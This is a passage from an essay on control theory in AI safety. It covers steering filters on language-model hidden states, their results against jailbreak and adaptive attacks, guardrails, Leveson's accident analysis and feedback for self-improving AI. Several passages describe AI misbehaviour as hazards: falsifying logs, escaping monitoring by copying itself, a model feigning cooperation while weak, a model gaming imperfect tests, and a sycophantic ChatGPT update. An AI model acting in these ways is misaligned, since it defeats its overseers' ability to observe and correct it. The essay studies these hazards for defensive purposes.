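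Suppose the hidden state were a single number that also served as its score, and α were 0.01, the value in the main experiment. If the model would move the state from 0.5 to −1, the filter requires the score to rise by at least 0.01, so it puts the state at 0.51. If the model would move the state from −1 to −1.2, the filter puts it at −0.988, which is better than before but still unsafe. If the model would move the state from −2 to −1, the filter does nothing, because the state is already improving fast enough.

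Tran and colleagues tested the filter on four open models with up to 9 billion parameters, using harmful requests it had not been trained on. They compared it with six other defences. The closest was SaP, which also learns a boundary between safe and unsafe hidden states, but builds it from flat surfaces. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the adaptive attack, which was not used to train the filter, the attacker optimises the prompt against the defended model.

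| Model | Nine known attacks, no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 67 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 76 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 63 | 25 |

The filter stopped almost all attacks of the kinds it was trained on. The results against adaptive attacks are a better measure of safety in practice, since real attackers adapt, but these results varied much more. On Llama2, adding safety reminders to the prompt worked about as well as BarrierSteer. But the reminders made the model refuse 68% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 43% under BarrierSteer, and cut its score on mathematics problems by more than half. BarrierSteer caused a similar drop on Qwen2, whose mathematics score fell from 25%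 to 13%.

A stronger correction blocks more attacks but also makes the model less useful. On Qwen2, raising the correction strength α from 0.01 to 0.3 reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 25% to about 1%. It also increased refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 70% and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 44%.

Some of the benefit seems to come from the control method. When Tran and colleagues used the same learned score only to decide when to give the hidden state a fixed push, the defence was much weaker. The method adds 2.4 milliseconds for each token it corrects, while SaP adds about 190.

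They also prove that after each correction the hidden state satisfies the inequality. A safe state therefore stays safe and an unsafe one moves towards safety, provided that the hidden state changes smoothly enough from one token to the next. The theorem is about the learned score, not the text, so it still holds if the network gives a good score to a hidden state that leads to instructions for a bomb. It also holds for both Gemma and Llama2, though the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time on one and 2% on the other. Much of that difference must come from the quality of the learned score, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

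### Looking ahead

A barrier function only checks whether the current state is acceptable. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, use reachability analysis to predict whether the text will become unacceptable later. They train a network to predict, from the hidden state, the worst score an offensive-language classifier will give the rest of the response. If the predicted score is bad, their method tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the best predicted score.

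They tested this on prompts that had led five open models to write something offensive. Their better version made 54% to 85% of the responses inoffensive, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 48% for two earlier methods. The same classifier provided the training signal and judged the results, so the experiment can't show whether people would agree with its judgments. Sometimes the filter made a response inoffensive by turning it into nonsense. In one example, it replaced a turn to sexual violence with a question about how it would feel to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

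As a warning system, the method raises many false alarms. On Llama2 it caught 98% of the offensive responses but also flagged 25% of the harmless ones. If one response in seven is offensive, which is close to the rate for Llama2 on one of the test sets, about six in ten alarms are false. That might be acceptable for a filter that makes small changes, but not for one that stops the conversation.

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, define failure by what happens in the world rather than by the model's words. They put language models in charge of a simulated car, a shopping account and a driving assistant, where failure is measurable, such as a collision or bankruptcy. The usual safeguard for a language model is to refuse, but a model that refuses to steer a car towards safety can cause a crash.

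Pandya and colleagues trained their guardrail by reinforcement learning, but with an objective that counts only the worst moment rather than the usual sum of rewards over time. Suppose one plan leaves a bank account $500 above its permitted minimum in each of the first two months, $100 below it in the third and $900 above it in the fourth, while another plan keeps the account $100 above the minimum throughout. The first plan has the higher total, but the second ranks higher under the guardrail's objective because it never breaks the limit. The researchers found that guardrails trained on outcomes detected danger more accurately than ones trained on text, without making the models worse at their tasks. The same guardrail could also protect different models, because it needs no access to their weights.

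This is probably the most convincing use of control theory on language models so far, because a collision is a much better definition of failure than a classifier's score for a sentence. But the guardrail has to cause many simulated collisions to learn, so the same method can't work for harms that nobody knows how to simulate, such as a chatbot gradually making somebody dependent on it.

### A safety margin that the theorem did not protect

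A filter can keep a model within a safety boundary but still let it get so close that a small error would carry it across. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) add a minimum distance from the boundary. Their filter uses a penalty that grows without limit as the model approaches that distance, and they prove that the model never gets closer. They also calculate how large a disturbance the filter can withstand. Of these proposals, theirs comes closest to a safety margin in control engineering.

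They tested the new filter on a toy transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. The limit on toxicity was 0.5, and the model had to stay at least 0.1 away from it. In 150 runs, an ordinary barrier filter typically let the model come within 0.08 of the limit, while the new filter typically kept it 0.34 away. Neither filter let the model cross the limit, but in about two of the 150 runs the new one let it come closer than 0.1, which the theorem had ruled out.

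Singh and colleagues think the likely reason is that the proof assumes continuous corrections, while the computer made them in steps, but they have not tested this explanation. The broomstick loop could overshoot for the same reason. The proof also assumes that corrections can be as large as necessary, but real actuators have limits, as the Gripen's did. Singh and colleagues say their guarantees apply to the mathematical model, not to any deployed language model.

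### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, applies the idea of control without needing an equation for the system being controlled. In her book Engineering a Safer World, she argues that accidents happen when control fails, usually at several levels of an organisation, and seldom have a single root cause. The controllers can be managers or regulators as well as machines. Each has to observe what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and have the means to do it. An analyst maps who controls what, then looks for ways any of these abilities could fail.

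OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 fits this scheme well. The company had no required test for sycophancy, its understanding of how people used ChatGPT was out of date, and it released the update despite its testers' unease. Only its means of acting worked. An analyst who had gone through these questions before the release might well have noticed the missing test.

In 2024, staff at the British government's AI Safety Institute used one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point for modelling how people might lose control of AI. The method replaces a vague fear with specific faults to look for. For example, an AI system could falsify its logs so that its operator can't observe it, or escape monitoring by copying itself to another computer. A regulator may have all the information it needs but too few people to analyse it. If a company automates its research, fewer employees remain who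 could notice and report problems.

Unlike a chemical plant, an AI system can act on the people who control it, for example by lobbying legislators or persuading its operators that all is well. The analyst therefore has to consider attacks from inside the system as well as faults. The method produces a list of hazards rather than a safety margin, and ranking them requires further evidence. But companies can use it now, and it covers managers and regulators, whom the filters leave out.

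### Steering a system that improves itself

The case for feedback seems strongest for AI systems that help build their successors. Since early 2025, some writers on alignment have argued that the field worries too much about giving the first system exactly the right values. They compare this to launching a rocket at Mars and never steering it. Over 225 million kilometres, ignoring gravity, an error of a thousandth of a degree at launch would make the rocket miss its aim by about 3,900 kilometres, more than the planet's radius. Real missions succeed because engineers measure the rocket's course and correct it along the way. On this view, developers should start with a reasonably aligned model, test each new generation and correct any drift before building the next.

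The broomstick loop shows that this would require tests that detect enough of the misalignment, though the starting point could be rough. If each step is one generation of AI, and every generation makes any misalignment 20% larger, then 20 generations without correction make it 38 times as large. Correction with a gain of 0.6 almost eliminates it over the same period. But if the developers' tests detect only a quarter of the misalignment, the effective gain falls to 0.15 and the misalignment grows by 5% a generation.

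AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers: they can stop the process. A company can pause after each generation of models for as long as its tests take, whereas nobody can pause a falling broomstick to wait for a late measurement. Competition makes pausing harder, but nothing technical prevents it.

Critics replied on an internet forum that nobody knows the dynamics of self-improvement, whereas rocket engineers can use the laws of motion to work out a good course and predict what a thruster will do. Another pointed out that AI systems may change in jumps, which could make trends from earlier generations badly misleading. A third objection is that an AI system could have the wrong goals from the beginning, rather than drift into them, and cooperate only while it is too weak to do otherwise. The tests would then show nothing wrong until it was too late to correct the system.

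The most damaging reply is that control theory doesn't solve the problem of measuring misalignment. It is useful when engineers can measure a system's error but can act on the system only indirectly. Developers can change any weight in a neural network directly, so if they had a reliable measure of misalignment, they could train the network to reduce it and would hardly need control theory. Without one, a controller is no better than the tests it relies on, and a model trained to pass imperfect tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Correction could still help, because developers could keep some tests out of training and use them only to decide when to stop. But better tests would help more than a better theory of feedback.

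Control theorists have long studied how much the unknown dynamics matter. Theory of Computing Report's *Small World Models* (2026), the text of a lecture that Benjamin Recht gave in March, explains that feedback can make up for a surprisingly bad model. Suppose that, without correction, one plant's error grows by 20% a step and another's shrinks by 20%. If the correction at each step subtracts 70% of the error at the start of that step for the first plant, and 30% for the second, both errors halve at each step and an observer could not tell the plants apart.

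Feedback can also make similar systems behave very differently. Recht cites an example by Karl Åström in which two systems behave almost identically until the same feedback is added to both, when it works on one and fails catastrophically on the other. The cause is a filter between the controller and the plant that slightly weakens the signals needed for stability. The Rohrs example is similar. Recht suspects that such cases are rare in small robotics projects, but he makes an exception for complex aerospace systems. Self-improving AI could belong in either group, so the critics' objection stands. However, it is a reason to study the dynamics on weaker systems, not to do without feedback.

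### Recht's criticism of both fields

Two weeks earlier, Recht (2026) had complained about both fields in *At least it's an ethos?*, another lecture from the same course. He describes the attitude in AI as "just do stuff", fix bugs as they appear, and expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable. He mocks AI safety researchers for believing they can make AI safe by paying billions for a superintelligence, which is unfair to the many who would prefer to slow down. But the belief he mocks extends beyond AI companies, since Bajcsy and Fisac also expect safety assurances to improve along with the models.

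Recht says control theorists want everyone to learn difficult mathematics before building anything, and he thinks the mathematics gives less security than it appears to. Nobody can calculate the true optimum for problems with many stages, so people calculate an approximation and can't be sure they are still solving the original problem. The linear quadratic regulator is the main exception, but Recht cites Doyle's counterexample as a reason not to rely on its margins. Robust control deals with this problem directly, but it is hard, and Recht isn't sure Berkeley, where he works, ever teaches it. He concludes that optimal control gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor".

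In his view, real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes. The aircraft in this history support him only in part, because experience and theory each revealed things that the other had missed. Flying the X-15 exposed the oscillation in its adaptive controller but didn't get it fixed. With the X-29, Stein learned from a short calculation what the design teams had not learned from a long search.

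If Recht is right about testing, changing a model after its release creates a problem for AI companies. An aircraft's design stays much the same through years of trials, so engineers can build on what they learn. But OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its release, so what testers had learned about one version did not fully apply to the next.
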